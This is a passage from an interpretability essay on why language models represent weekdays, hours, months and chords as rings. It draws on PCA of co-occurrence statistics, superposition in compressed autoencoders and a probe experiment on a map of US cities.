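| Day wave | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Hour wave | 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 | 2 | 3 and 4 |
| Day wave times hour wave | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 4 | 5 to 8 |

Four mixed patterns, each with a variance of 0.2, together account for 0.8 of the total variance of 2.6, or 31%, which is more than the 25% for a disc of hue and saturation. A researcher who plots only the first four components would find a weekday ring and a separate hour ring, with no sign of an interaction.

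A mixed pattern's eigenvalue is the product of the eigenvalues of the two waves that make it up. Since both are below 1, the product is smaller than either, and the mixed pattern ranks below both waves. Two clean structures in the leading components are therefore weak evidence that a code is additive.

The ranking can also mislead if the day part is sharper, because a second, faster day wave could then have an eigenvalue of 0.3 and push the mixed patterns further down the list. It can also mislead if the day and hour waves have equal eigenvalues. PCA could then pick any perpendicular axes in their shared four-dimensional space, so a plot of the first two components might blend the rings.

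Whether the mixed patterns exist depends on what the model fits. In the example, it fits the ratio *R* itself. If it fit log *R* instead, the mixed eigenvalues would be exactly zero and the code would be additive, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. Karkada and colleagues proved a similar result for a model that combines the time of year with yes-or-no attributes. Their matrix *M* only approximates the logarithm, so some interaction could remain, especially for words that rarely appear together.

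Word analogies provide some evidence about which version fits text better. In "man is to woman as king is to queen", royalty and gender form an additive code. Korchinski and colleagues found that, on Wikipedia text, embeddings built from the logarithm completed analogies more accurately than those built from the ratio. But a transformer isn't trained to reproduce either matrix, so we can't infer from this result how large the interaction is in its activations.

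### When the statistics don't factorise

Co-occurrence in real text might not split into a day part and an hour part, judging by results for calendar dates. When Karkada and colleagues treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the 365 dates formed one closed loop, like the one Peng and colleagues found in text-embedding models. The co-occurrence of two dates evidently depends mostly on the time between them, not on whether they share a month or a day number.

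Counting how often different times appear together in text could show whether the hours of the week form one loop or split into separate day and hour parts. If they form one loop, "Tuesday 11 p.m." should appear more often with "Wednesday 1 a.m.", two hours later, than with "Wednesday 11 p.m.", a day later. If day and hour are separate, the opposite should be true. Separate parts seem more likely, because timetables and opening hours often repeat the same clock time on several days. That would also fit the split between clock time and weekday in Llama 3.1 8B. Neither Karkada and colleagues nor Storan and colleagues report this count.

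The seasonal-word experiment suggests that other words would also affect the representation. "Breakfast" depends mainly on the hour and "weekend" mainly on the day, which would favour separate structures for hour and day. Words such as "brunch" and "nightclub" depend on both, and many such words would strengthen the interaction between the two.

Musical chords show how an interaction between two variables can appear in the leading components. Storan and colleagues studied the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. A chord has two variables, its root note and whether it is major or minor. The co-occurrence of chords hardly changed when every chord moved up by the same interval, or when a mirror-image operation swapped major and minor. Averaging over these symmetries preserved 82% of the variation in the co-occurrence matrix.

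The first two components showed the major and minor chords as two interleaved circles in the same plane. Changing a chord from major to minor rotates it by a fixed angle, so the vector for this change depends on the root, whereas an additive code would use the same vector for every root. This interaction is immediately visible because the root and the major–minor distinction are not independent in the statistics.

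### Correlated words in a small space

The month ring is hard to explain under the usual account of superposition, in which features have nearly perpendicular directions to limit interference. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) showed that overlap between these directions can help when features tend to occur together.

They described each passage of Wikipedia text by which of 10,000 common words it contains, ignoring word order. They then trained a small network, an autoencoder, to compress this list into fewer numbers and rebuild it. If *f*ᵢ is 1 when word *i* is present and 0 otherwise, and *w*ᵢ is the word's direction in the compressed space, the rebuilt value is

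ReLU( |*w*ᵢ|² *f*ᵢ + Σ (*w*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ) *f*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ ),

where the sum covers all other words, *b*ᵢ is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The sum is the interference. In the usual account it is noise, which a negative *b*ᵢ and the ReLU remove.

"December" is evidence for "Christmas", so a positive overlap between their directions helps the network reconstruct its input. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the network rebuilt it at 0.2 instead of 1. In 81% of the test passages that contained "Christmas", the surrounding words brought the value closer to 1. A passage that mentions every month adds little to the value, because the months' directions are spread evenly around a ring and nearly cancel.

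When the network had 1,000 dimensions for 10,000 words, the directions for the months formed a ring in calendar order. PCA on the raw word lists gave the same ring, so the network's ring came from the text. The days of the week also formed a ring when Prieto and colleagues repeated the experiment on web pages.

The ring disappeared when the network had more dimensions. In a simplified version with twelve artificial months, the ring was present with up to five dimensions. With six to ten, the network placed months in opposite pairs, and with twelve, it gave each month its own perpendicular direction. On Wikipedia, the months became nearly perpendicular at a size where Roman numerals still formed an orderly curve. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, preserved groups of related words at larger sizes, because sharing a few directions takes smaller weights than giving every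 word its own.

This differs from the theory of Karkada and colleagues, in which the ring remains as added dimensions reproduce the co-occurrence matrix more exactly. The autoencoder only has to record which words are present, so similarity between months is no help once it has enough dimensions to represent each month separately. A language model also has to predict what follows, and there similarity helps because similar months have similar continuations. Llama 3.1 8B has a weekday ring despite its 4,096 dimensions, which fits the explanation based on prediction, but superposition may still leave it short of dimensions.

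### A shape without a use

Both accounts explain why a shape appears, but neither shows that later layers use it. The waves come from word counts and the overlaps come from compression, whatever the rest of the network does. GPT-2, for example, has a weekday ring but can't do weekday arithmetic.

The link to language models is also partly empirical, because the proofs cover word embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) notes that co-occurrence accounts describe a static geometry, while a transformer changes its representations layer by layer. Pairwise word counts explain even less about quantities that a model infers from a prompt, such as the mean and spread of a list of random numbers.

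A map can also form because the training task requires it. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to name the compass direction between pairs of the 1,000 largest US cities. Each pair appeared only once, so no two cities appeared together more often than any others. A linear probe still recovered the coordinates of cities left out of the probe's training, with an *R*² of 0.98.

They then tested whether the network used those coordinates. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only the directions that encoded the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed those directions.

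The network learned this map as two linear coordinates because subtracting one city's coordinates from another's gives the direction between them. In a language model, a map could come from word counts, from a need to compare places, or from both. We can't tell which from the shape alone, and an intervention like this one can show only whether the model uses the map now.
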